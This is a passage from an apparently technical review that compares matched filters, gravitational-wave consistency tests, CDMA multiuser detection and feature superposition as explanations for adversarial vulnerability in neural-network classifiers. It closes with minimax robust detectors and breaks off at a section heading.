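One of the networks counts against the claim that robustness requires low dimension. It was 43% accurate under attack, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of its samples were recognisable. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the samples for horses, dogs and deer looked like the animals, and their ratios were between 80 and 140. Low ratios therefore do seem to reflect something about what the network accepts. But even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

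### Normalising the score in the wrong space

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores an image-text pair by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This is ACE's score without the whitening, with the text embedding as the template.

The experiment accepted an image if its CLIP cosine similarity with the text was at least 0.6. This is a very strict threshold, since photographs of cats reach only about 0.3 with the text "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. The accepted images still had a participation ratio of over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Prompts of random letters and prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" gave the same result, and in both cases the images looked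 like noise, even though they matched the text better than real photographs do by CLIP's measure.

CLIP's rule is highly selective in the embedding space. The tested version uses embeddings of 512 numbers, and fewer than one random direction in 10⁴⁹ has a cosine of 0.6 or more with a given text's embedding. But the attacker changes pixels, and the encoder reduces 150,528 pixel values to those 512 numbers. Even an image that exactly matches a chosen embedding could be changed slightly in about 150,000 independent directions with almost no effect on the score.

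Normalising the score penalises only the off-template energy that the encoder preserves. ACE, by contrast, measures the angle on the received data, so a jammer can improve the angle only by sending a signal that more closely resembles the template. To get the same protection, an image classifier would need a check on the image itself, as gravitational-wave searches apply consistency tests to the recorded data.

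## Matched filters and neural networks compared in gravitational-wave searches

Gravitational-wave astronomers use both matched filters and neural networks to search the same recordings for the same signals, so the two methods can be compared directly. The matched filter is easy to fool, even when no one is trying to fool it. It works in practice because astronomers add a second check on the recorded data.

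When two black holes orbit each other and merge, they send out ripples in space-time called gravitational waves. LIGO, a pair of detectors at Hanford and Livingston in the United States, records them as tiny changes in length. The signal is a chirp, an oscillation that rises in frequency and strength until the merger. Its exact shape depends on the masses and spins of the black holes, which nobody knows beforehand, so astronomers compare the data with a bank of templates.

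*Unified χ² discriminators for gravitational wave searches from compact coalescing binaries* (Dhurandhar, 2025) gives an example of a bank with about a million templates, for objects of 1 to 100 solar masses. Designers usually space the templates so that, after whitening, every expected signal has a cosine of at least 0.97 with one of them. At worst, a signal's score is then 3% too low, and the search misses about a tenth of the detectable mergers because the volume of space it covers depends on the cube of its range.

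*Convolutional neural networks* (Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2019) describes how PyCBC, a standard search program, uses a bank of templates. The program computes every template's score at every moment and keeps the peaks above a threshold. A peak becomes a candidate only if the same template also peaks at the other site within the time light takes to travel between the two. To measure the false-alarm rate, the program shifts one site's recording by more than that travel time and repeats the search. Any candidates found this way must be coincidences of noise.

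### Why glitches score highly

Astronomers scale the score so that it has a standard deviation of 1 in noise. If the noise were Gaussian, a single template would score above 8 less than once in 10¹⁵ independent trials. But real recordings also contain glitches, short bursts of noise from the instrument or its surroundings. Gebhard and colleagues put the rate of glitches at up to several a minute. Some have known causes, such as scattered laser light, but the causes of others, including a brief type called a blip, are poorly understood.

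A matched filter can give a high score to a glitch that looks nothing like a merger, because it ignores the part of the data orthogonal to its template. For example, a glitch whose cosine with the template is only 0.1 scores 9 if its length after whitening is 90 times the noise's standard deviation.

### Splitting the score into bands

*A χ² time-frequency discriminator for gravitational wave detection* (Allen, 2004) describes a consistency test that Allen invented in 1996 for data from a LIGO prototype. When his group converted the filter's detections to sound, many did not sound like a chirp, in which the low frequencies arrive first. He therefore divided the template into p frequency bands and checked how much each contributed to the score.

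The bands are narrow where the detector is sensitive and wide where it is not, so that a real signal should contribute equally in each. If band j contributes z_j to the total score z, each z_j should be close to z/p. Allen's statistic measures the departure from an even split:

χ² = p Σⱼ (z_j − z/p)²

Suppose p = 4 and the total score is 8. If each band contributes 2, χ² is 0. If one band contributes all 8, the differences from 2 are 6, −2, −2 and −2, their squares add to 48, and χ² is 4 × 48 = 192. Noise makes the split slightly unequal even for a perfect signal. Each difference has a variance of (1/p)(1 − 1/p), so χ² averages p − 1, which is 3 here. A signal that matches the template adds the same amount to every band and leaves this average unchanged, however strong it is.

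The last two rows of the table show Allen's own examples, a simulated merger added to detector noise and a real glitch.

| Input | Contributions of the four bands | Total score | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 0 |
| One band only | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 192 |
| Simulated merger | 2.25, 2.44, 1.87, 2.64 | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Glitch | 0.23, 0.84, 5.57, 2.33 | 8.97 | 68.4 |

The matched filter barely distinguishes the merger from the glitch, but a χ² test separates them. The merger has a χ² of 1.3, and a real signal in Gaussian noise would give a value at least that high 73% of the time. The glitch has a χ² of 68.4, which such a signal would reach or exceed only about once in 10¹⁴ times.

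A fixed limit on χ² would reject some loud signals, because no template fits exactly. Allen shows that the mismatch adds κz² to the average χ², where z is the score, κ is at most 1/cos²θ − 1, and θ is the angle between signal and template. When cos θ is 0.97, the mismatch adds at most 4 at a score of 8 and at most 57 at a score of 30. A glitch confined to one of four bands would have a χ² of 2,700 at a score of 30, so a limit that rises with the score can still separate glitches like this from signals. PyCBC lowers the scores of peaks with high χ².

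Allen reports that using many bands (large p) works poorly on real data, partly because it spreads a glitch across them and dilutes its effect.

### A general form of the test

Allen's statistic measures part of the energy that the matched filter ignores, which makes the search more selective, as Kelly's test and ABORT do for radar. Dhurandhar shows that all tests of this kind project the whitened data onto a chosen set of directions at right angles to the template and take the squared length of the result. With p bands, Allen's test uses p − 1 directions.

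Searches typically test for off-template energy in a few tens to a hundred directions, although a stretch of data may contain a million numbers. Measuring all the off-template energy would be less sensitive because the total noise energy varies more. In three directions, noise has an average energy of 3 with a standard deviation of 2.4, so a glitch that adds 100 is obvious. In a million directions, the standard deviation is about 1,400, so the same glitch would go unnoticed. The test is therefore powerful only if the designer correctly guesses which directions will contain the glitches' energy.

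Dhurandhar describes how to choose the directions for blips, which resemble short, smoothly fading oscillations. The designer generates many such shapes, removes the part of each that lies along the template, and finds the few directions, six in this case, that capture most of what remains. On 4,000 real blips and a matching set of simulated mergers, the resulting test distinguished blips from mergers better than Allen's test did at every false-alarm rate.

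### Networks in Gaussian noise and on real recordings

In noise without glitches, a trained network can detect signals about as well as a bank of matched-filter templates. Gabbard, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Matching matched filtering with deep networks for gravitational-wave astronomy*, trained a convolutional network on one-second stretches of simulated Gaussian noise, half of which contained a simulated black-hole merger. They compared it with a bank of 8,056 templates on the same data. The two had nearly the same detection rates, though the network was slightly better for faint signals at high false-alarm rates and the bank was slightly better for strong signals at low false-alarm rates.

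This agrees with theory, since Yan and colleagues showed that a bank of matched filters is itself a simple neural network, and picking the bank's largest score is not quite optimal. But Gabbard and colleagues compared detection rates across signal strengths only at false-alarm rates of one in a thousand or higher. With one-second samples, one in a thousand would mean a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Their simulated noise also had no glitches, which they acknowledge strongly affect real searches.

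Gebhard and colleagues added simulated mergers to real LIGO recordings and trained a network on 32,768 eight-second examples. The network gave an output for every moment, based on two seconds of data from both sites. It recovered about 89% of the added signals, with a false positive every 19.5 minutes on average. It also detected every confirmed black-hole merger in the catalogue of the time. The one event it missed was a neutron-star merger, and its training had included none of these.

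The 89% depends on the mix of signals in the test. Gebhard and colleagues spread the signals' strengths evenly between 5 and 20, whereas most real mergers are distant and faint. The network found practically all the test signals with strengths above about 11. False positives are a greater obstacle, because the network produces one every 19.5 minutes, or about 2,200 a month. Gebhard and colleagues conclude that a network alone can't establish a detection but could quickly flag moments for a slower search to examine.

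### Detections on constructed inputs

Gebhard and colleagues also tested what their network responds to. They took three seconds of recorded noise and chose a false target output, a detection lasting a tenth of a second with nothing before or after it. They kept the network's weights fixed and changed the recording in 256 gradient steps to bring the output closer to this target. Then they subtracted the original noise from the result to see what they had added.

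If the network responded only to mergers, the added part should have looked like a chirp. Sometimes it did, but in other cases it had no visible resemblance to one, and the network still gave a confident detection. The method also succeeded under three constraints that rule out a normal signal:

- The recording could never go below zero.
- It had to be exactly zero for a quarter of a second around the supposed merger.
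- Its values had to stay within a narrow range around zero.

Gebhard and colleagues accept that such constrained inputs would probably never occur in a detector. They worry more about the unconstrained ones, some of which were ordinary noise with small changes. They judged the results by eye and did not estimate how often similar inputs might arise by chance.

For a single matched filter, the smallest disturbance that produces a detection is a multiple of the whitened template, so it would look like a merger. The network's local weight vectors evidently include other patterns, but the search method may also explain some of the difference. Gebhard and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each data point separately. Applied to a matched filter, Adam would tend to change every point by a similar amount, keeping the template's signs but distorting its shape.

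The first constraint would not prevent a matched filter from triggering either. Removing the negative half of a chirp and doubling the rest leaves the score unchanged. Each frequency band also contributes about as much as before, so the result of Allen's test would change little. The classical search therefore accepts some physically impossible inputs too. Gebhard and colleagues did not run their constructed inputs through it, so their experiment doesn't establish how many it would have rejected.

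### How later networks compare

By 2025, networks had come much closer to the classical search on real noise. *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* (Nagarajan and Messenger, 2025) describes 11 sources of bias in such networks and a new network, Sage, designed to reduce them.

Several of the biases make low-mass objects, whose signals last longer, harder to detect. A network given only one second of data misses the early part of a long signal. Training sets can also contain too few long signals. If both masses are drawn evenly from 7 to 50 solar masses, only 4.6% of the signals last more than four seconds, although the longest last about 11.

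The usual measure of success can hide this bias because it gives more weight to heavy mergers. One version of Sage did better than PyCBC on that measure but found 551 fewer signals.

The table shows how many simulated mergers each search found in a month of real LIGO noise. AresGW was the best earlier network on this test, and MFCNN was another entrant in the public challenge that supplied the data.

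| Search | Found at ten false alarms a month | Found at one false alarm a month |
|---|---|---|
| PyCBC | 4,364 | 3,857 |
| Sage, with noise spectra from the test month | 4,760 | 4,290 |
| Sage, without them | 4,731 | 3,306 |
| AresGW | 3,878 | 2,893 |
| MFCNN | 444 | 89 |

At the stricter rate, the best version of Sage found 11.2% more signals than PyCBC. Its training examples used noise spectra (the strength of the noise at each frequency) measured in the test month. This is partly fair, because a matched-filter search also measures the spectrum of the data it searches, but a network would need retraining to keep up with a live detector. Without those spectra, Sage found more signals than PyCBC at ten false alarms a month but fewer at one.

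That reversal suggests that the network's main weakness was a few noise events with very high scores. The result is also fragile, because in a single month the loudest noise event more or less sets the threshold for one false alarm. Two other choices favoured Sage. Nagarajan and Messenger selected among five saved versions of each network by counting the signals each version found in the test data, and they note that nobody had tuned PyCBC for the masses in this test.

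Sage has no separate consistency test, but it rejected glitches about as well as PyCBC did in a test month with about 16,500 glitches at Hanford and 28,700 at Livingston. Training on real noise seems to have helped, because networks trained on it separated signals from noise more clearly than one trained on simulated Gaussian noise. A network can therefore learn to reject glitches without a separate consistency test if its training data contain the glitches it has to reject.

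In *CoBiTS*, VanDyke, Wu and Bose (2025) trained a network to tell mergers from glitches in data from one site. It gives separate scores for the presence of a signal and of a glitch, so it can report both at once. It did nearly as well as a matched filter combined with Allen's test on recordings without glitches, and much better when a blip overlapped the signal. An overlapping blip puts Allen's test at a disadvantage because the glitch's energy raises χ² even though the merger is real.

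Another remedy is to remove the glitch first. Tolley (2024), in *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time*, modeled scattered-light glitches and used matched filters to find and subtract them. This recovered simulated mergers that the gravitational-wave search had missed.

VanDyke and colleagues trained CoBiTS on only two types of glitch, blips and scattered light, and tested it on one example each of two unfamiliar types. It classified one as a glitch but not the other, and gave both low signal scores. Two examples are little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar glitches in general. The main test used 2,000 recordings without a signal, which is too few to measure the very low false-alarm rates that a search needs.

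### Glitches do not adapt to the test

A designer can study past glitches, choose directions in which they have a lot of energy, and expect future glitches to be similar. An opponent who knew those directions could avoid putting energy in them.

A small change would let Allen's glitch pass the χ² test. The smallest change that spreads the glitch's score evenly over the four bands, while keeping the total at 8.97, has a Euclidean length of √χ², or 8.3 times the noise's standard deviation. One second of whitened noise with 8,192 samples has a length of about 91 in the same units. A change less than a tenth the size of the noise would therefore reduce χ² from 68.4 to zero, and the altered glitch would still look nothing like a merger. The same calculation applies to every test in Dhurandhar's family, because an opponent can always subtract the part of the input that the test measures. Statistical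 checks meant to expose adversarial images have also failed against opponents who adapted their attacks to the checks.

The requirement that both sites record the signal is harder to get around, because an opponent would have to disturb two distant instruments with the right timing. It adds a second measurement, whereas Allen's test is only a further check on the first.

Allen's test also relies on physics to predict how a real signal's score should divide among the frequency bands. No theory predicts how much of a classifier's score for "cat" should come from the ears and how much from the fur. A designer would have to estimate those shares from examples, so the check would be another learned detector.

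## Interference between features that share dimensions

A layer of a neural network has to represent many features of its input at once, often more than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions then overlap, and each active feature distorts the measured strength of those it overlaps with. A gravitational-wave search can usually avoid this problem by looking for one merger at a time, because signals from two mergers rarely arrive together. Mobile phone engineers faced the same problem when many users had to transmit in the same band at once.

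Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey research on this kind of storage, which is known as superposition. In the standard model, feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The layer holds the sum

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

A later layer can read feature j by taking the inner product of h with vⱼ:

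vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The sum on the right is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that common networks exceed this limit. ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

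### Many users on one channel

In code-division multiple access (CDMA), which third-generation mobile networks use, each user multiplies every bit by a personal spreading code. The codes are of the same kind as those that protect against jamming, but here they serve to tell users apart. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, write the received signal as a sum over users:

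x = Σ Aᵢbᵢdᵢ + noise

Here dᵢ is user i's code, scaled to length 1, bᵢ is the user's current bit (+1 or −1), and Aᵢ is the amplitude at which the signal arrives. A matched filter for user j gives

dⱼᵀx = Aⱼbⱼ + Σ Aᵢbᵢ(dⱼᵀdᵢ) + noise, summed over all i ≠ j

Apart from the noise, this is the network's readout with aᵢ = Aᵢbᵢ and vᵢ = dᵢ. Reading every feature along its own direction is therefore the same as running a bank of matched filters. This parallel is an inference from the formulas, since the arguments in the studies of adversarial examples described below are based on the geometry of networks and don't use radio theory.

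Overlap does the most damage when an interfering user is much closer to the receiver than the wanted user. Suppose two codes have an overlap of 0.1, and the wanted signal arrives with amplitude 1 and the interfering signal with amplitude 20. The interferer then adds 2 or −2 to the score, depending on its bit. If the wanted bit is +1 and the interferer's bit is −1, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the receiver reads the wrong bit even without noise. In open space, two equally powerful transmitters produce this difference in amplitude when one is 20 times farther away than the other. Engineers call this the near–far problem. De Lamare and Sampaio-Neto (2013) note in *Adaptive Space-Time Decision Feedback Neural Detectors with Data Selection* that a filter matched to one user's code does nothing to suppress the other users.

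The decorrelating detector solves the problem by using all the matched filters' scores together. Let R be the matrix of overlaps, with 1 on the diagonal and dᵢᵀdⱼ elsewhere. Without noise, the list of scores is R times the list of signals Aᵢbᵢ, so multiplying the scores by R⁻¹ recovers the signals exactly. In the example, the scores are −1 and −19.9, and the estimate of the wanted signal is

(−1 + 0.1 × 19.9) / (1 − 0.1²) = 0.99 / 0.99 = 1

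The amplitudes don't appear in R, so the cancellation works however strong the interferer is, but it also amplifies the noise. With two users and an overlap of ρ, the noise's standard deviation grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.005 for ρ = 0.1 and 2.3 for ρ = 0.9.

Another standard detector balances interference against noise by using the weights Σ⁻¹dⱼ, where Σ is the covariance of the received signal. It is the matched filter for coloured noise if the other users are treated as part of the noise. The wanted user's own contribution to Σ changes only the scale of the weights. Karakasis and Saad note that the two detectors become the same as the noise approaches zero.

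### When the overlaps have no inverse

*The Magic of Superposition* (2021), a survey of wireless systems, notes that non-orthogonal codes let a network serve more users but cause interference. The decorrelating detector can remove this interference only if there are no more users than values in each code, a condition that *Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2008) states explicitly. With more users, at least one code is a linear combination of the others, so some nonzero pattern of transmissions cancels out. The correlation matrix R maps that pattern to zero, so it lacks the inverse that the detector needs.

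For example, take three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. Each pair has an overlap of −½:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| v₂ | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| v₃ | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Every row adds up to zero, so h is zero when all three features are equally active, just as it is when none is active. No readout can tell the two cases apart. *Fast Decoder for Overloaded Uniquely Decodable Synchronous Optical CDMA* (2019) makes the same point about radio-style codes in optical fibre. With more users than code values, no detector can separate the signals in general, even as the noise approaches zero.

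According to Shi and colleagues, if a layer with m dimensions represents d uncorrelated features of equal variance, any linear readout loses at least (d − m)/d of the features' total variance. For 1,000 features in 512 dimensions, the minimum loss is about 49%.

Networks can still use such layers because most features are usually inactive. If only the first of the three features is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, which gives the exact values of all three features. Radio receivers can benefit from inactivity too. In *Reduced-Dimension Multiuser Detection*, Xie, Eldar and Goldsmith (2011) designed a receiver for systems in which few users transmit at once, and found that the number of filters it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

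An attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If a hundred features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, and the attacker activates each at 0.2 with the right sign, together they add 2 to feature j's reading, as much as the nearby transmitter did. With random signs, they would typically change it by 0.2. A network can learn a threshold that removes ordinary interference, but a threshold high enough to remove this much would also remove weak genuine activations.

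The possible gain depends on how many features the layer has per dimension. When d directions are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to d/m − 1. For 1,000 features in 512 dimensions, the sum is 0.95. An attacker who could freely set every activation except feature j's could change feature j's reading by up to √0.95, or 0.98, times the length of the disturbance. That is almost as much as a direct change of the same length to feature j would achieve.

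### Attacks on a network with known features

Stevinson and colleagues tested this mechanism on a task where they could compute the correct answer for any altered input. Each class has its own inputs, which are between 0 and 1 and mostly zero, and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. The networks were over 95% accurate. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct class.

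Suppose three classes have one input each, and their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2, an arrangement that Stevinson and colleagues use as an illustration. With inputs (0.4, 0.5, 0), the first two classes score 0.40 and 0.50, so class 2 correctly wins. Raising the third input to 0.1 changes these scores to 0.47 and 0.43, so class 1 wins, even though the first two inputs haven't changed and the second is still the largest. The third class itself scores only 0.03.

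For an attack from class s to class t, the most effective disturbance of a given length is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with disturbances found by repeated gradient steps. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random disturbances it was zero. Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger networks.

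These high cosines are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. In a linear network, δ is the weight vector for the difference between two scores, so a good search would find it whether or not the directions overlapped. The attack is tied to superposition because training aligned each class's inputs with that class's readout direction, so an unrelated class's input changes in proportion to its overlap with w_t − w_s.

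The controls provide stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs alone. They also measured accuracy under disturbances of length 0.2:

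| Width of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy with one class per dimension is below 100% presumably because this measure also counts disturbances that change the correct class. The number of classes also increases from left to right in each row, which makes the task harder because the two largest totals tend to be closer together. But the number of classes can't explain the whole effect, since accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5.

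Results on the same task suggest why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks arrange their directions the same way apart from a rotation, their most effective disturbances are identical. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

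### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They placed a narrow layer just before the ten class scores and varied its width.

For every successful attack, they used the gradients to estimate how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score. They compared these effects with the overlap between each class's readout direction and w_t − w_s. They left out the true and target classes, which would agree anyway. The table gives the average correlation and the accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255.

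| Width of the layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The same trend appeared in two other network designs and on three other image collections. A ResNet-50 with a layer of width 2 was still 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and had a correlation of 0.80, so poor accuracy in the narrowest transformer doesn't explain the result.

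However, part of the trend comes from the measurement itself. A layer of width 2 leaves few directions in which an attack can move the representation. If ten classes were spaced evenly around a circle, even a movement in a random direction that favoured the target over the true class would give an average correlation of about 0.6. When the ten class directions are nearly at right angles, the other eight classes barely overlap with the attack, so there is little to correlate.

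The last column is harder to reconcile with interference as the main cause. Widening the layer reduced the average overlap fivefold, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points, and it fell from 20% to 15% as a share of the images each network classified correctly without an attack. Stevinson and colleagues take the small gain as evidence that the vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with the width. The small gain also implies that something other than overlap among the class directions kept the wide networks vulnerable. That could still be superposition in earlier layers, whose features nobody has listed.

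A further test used networks without a narrow layer and applied increasingly strong penalties on large weights during training. This reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. However, the correlation describes which classes an attack affects, not how easily it succeeds. Having fewer dimensions would also raise the correlation here too.

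### Whether robust networks have less superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions in small networks and in one direction in an image classifier.

The small networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them with a ReLU layer. Such a network stores more features when fewer are active at once, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying the share of active features in the data from 100% down to 10%. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. For attacks computed directly from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99.

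Vulnerability also rose under gradient attacks, but it dipped when the networks stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, possibly because each feature then overlaps with only one other. Vulnerability therefore depends on more than the amount of superposition.

The second experiment kept the data the same and changed the training. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given level of sparsity. In the pair of networks compared in detail, the average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Many adversarially trained networks were also more robust than would be expected from their remaining superposition.

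In their third experiment, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, some normally and some to resist disturbances of length 1, 3 or 5. The true features of these networks are unknown, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of them. When allowed 8, 16 or 32 directions per vector, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

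They also counted active autoencoder features. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 were active for normal images and 351 for images altered by many gradient steps. This fits an attack that works through many features at once, but the fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128.

Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they know of nothing other than reduced superposition that would lower it, but adversarial training also makes networks ignore faint detail. The activations may then vary in fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead calculated an effective number of features from how evenly activity was spread across an autoencoder's features. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard for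 a network of that size, but could increase it when the network had spare capacity. This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition.

### Interference or faint features

Interference and faint features can each make a detector vulnerable without the other. The earlier example, with a strong feature A and a faint feature B in two dimensions, has no superposition, yet an attack could fool the optimal detector almost every time. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, no class's evidence is fainter than another's, and a detector that compared the totals would have no adversarial examples by their definition. The compressed networks are vulnerable because they have too few dimensions to compute that comparison. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how much superposition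 contributes to vulnerability in ordinary deep networks.

The two causes may also be connected. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If the same happens in image classifiers, the reduced overlap that Gorton and Lewis found in adversarially trained networks could be a side effect of losing those features rather than the cause of the networks' robustness.

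Widening every layer while keeping the data fixed could separate the explanations. Interference should then decrease, while a faint feature would remain just as easy to reverse. The vision transformers are only a partial test, because just one layer changed width, but their results favour the faint-feature explanation. Gorton and Lewis note that there is no known way to control superposition directly in a real network.

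Another test would repeat the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network trained on altered, apparently mislabelled images learned to classify normal ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this works because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, a new network should learn less from them when its features overlap differently from those of the network used to make the alterations. If the alterations instead contain faint features that predict the label in the data, the pattern of overlaps should matter much less.

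A third test could be to train a network adversarially on artificial data and give it enough dimensions to store every feature at right angles. The features would then not interfere with each other, so the superposition account gives no reason for the network to drop faint ones. Detection theory predicts that the network would still give faint features less weight, as the robust detector did with feature B.

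## Tests designed for a bounded adversary

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that the noise is fixed before the engineer designs the detector. If an opponent can alter the input after seeing the detector, the engineer can instead look for the detector with the lowest error rate under the worst alteration the opponent is allowed to make. Statisticians call such a detector minimax, because it minimises the maximum error.

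### Limiting the weight of one observation

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, solved this problem for tests that combine many independent observations. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the ratios for the single observations, so one ratio close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others. Huber's test replaces each ratio Λ(xⱼ) with

max(c′, min(c″, Λ(xⱼ)))

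before multiplying. No observation can then count for more than c″ in favour of the signal or for less than c′.

In Huber's model, most observations come from the expected distribution, but an opponent can draw a small share from any distribution. Saha and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that Huber found a least favourable pair, the two distributions, one allowed under each hypothesis, that are hardest to tell apart. Their likelihood ratio is the clipped ratio, with limits that depend on how much of the data the opponent controls. The clipped test is the best test for this pair and makes no more errors on any other pair the model allows, so it is minimax.

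Suppose that each observation has a mean of 0 without the signal and 1 with it, and that σ = 1. If the opponent controls 5% of the observations, Huber's equations limit each observation's likelihood ratio to between 0.39 and 2.6. At 1%, the limits widen to 0.21 and 4.9. If nine observations are 0 and the tenth is 20, the ordinary likelihood ratio for all ten is e¹⁵, over three million to one in favour of the signal, entirely because of the tenth observation. With the 5% limits, the ratio is 35 to 1 in favour of noise.

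According to *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017), engineers widely use clipped tests to deal with outliers, including when detecting a known signal in nearly Gaussian noise. Saha and Ramdas extended these tests to handle an opponent who chooses each corruption after seeing the earlier data. But the method needs a least favourable pair, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that some robust testing problems don't have one.

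An adversarial example usually changes every pixel slightly rather than a few pixels drastically. No single pixel has an extreme likelihood ratio, so limits chosen for outliers do little, and the detector needs different weights.

### The best weights under an ℓ∞ limit

Take two equally common classes with means +μ and −μ in white noise, and an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε. The attacker can lower a linear detector's score by ε‖w‖₁, so the error rate under the worst attack is

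Φ(−(wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖))

If every weight has the same sign as its coordinate of μ, the numerator wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁ is the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A coordinate with |μᵢ| below ε can only reduce this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives weights in proportion to |μᵢ| − ε, just as it gave the template when there was no attacker. The minimax weights are therefore

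wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

and the error rate under the worst attack is Φ(−‖w‖/σ).

This derivation covers only linear detectors. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that no nonlinear detector does better. Their proof uses an attack that moves the two classes towards each other, shifting each coordinate by ε or |μᵢ|, whichever is smaller. The shifted classes are Gaussian with means +w and −w. Even the best detector for this attack would have an error rate of Φ(−‖w‖/σ).

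For example, let one coordinate of μ be 1 and a hundred others be 0.1, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The attacker can erase the signal in each of the hundred weak coordinates, so the minimax detector uses only the strong one.

| Detector | No attack | Changes of 0.05 | Changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matched filter | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10% |
| Minimax filter | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

The faint coordinates contain half of the signal's energy, and discarding them makes errors about ten times as common when nobody attacks. The minimax filter is better only if the attacker can change each coordinate by more than about 0.06.

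In the model of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training reduces the weight on a faint feature by treating every coordinate as noisier than it is. The ℓ∞ limit is more abrupt and sets the weight to exactly zero once ε reaches the size of the feature. Bhagoji and colleagues independently reached the same explanation for why useful features can be non-robust, which is that the attacker's limit uses a different measure of distance than the noise does.

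### Estimating the disturbance along with the class

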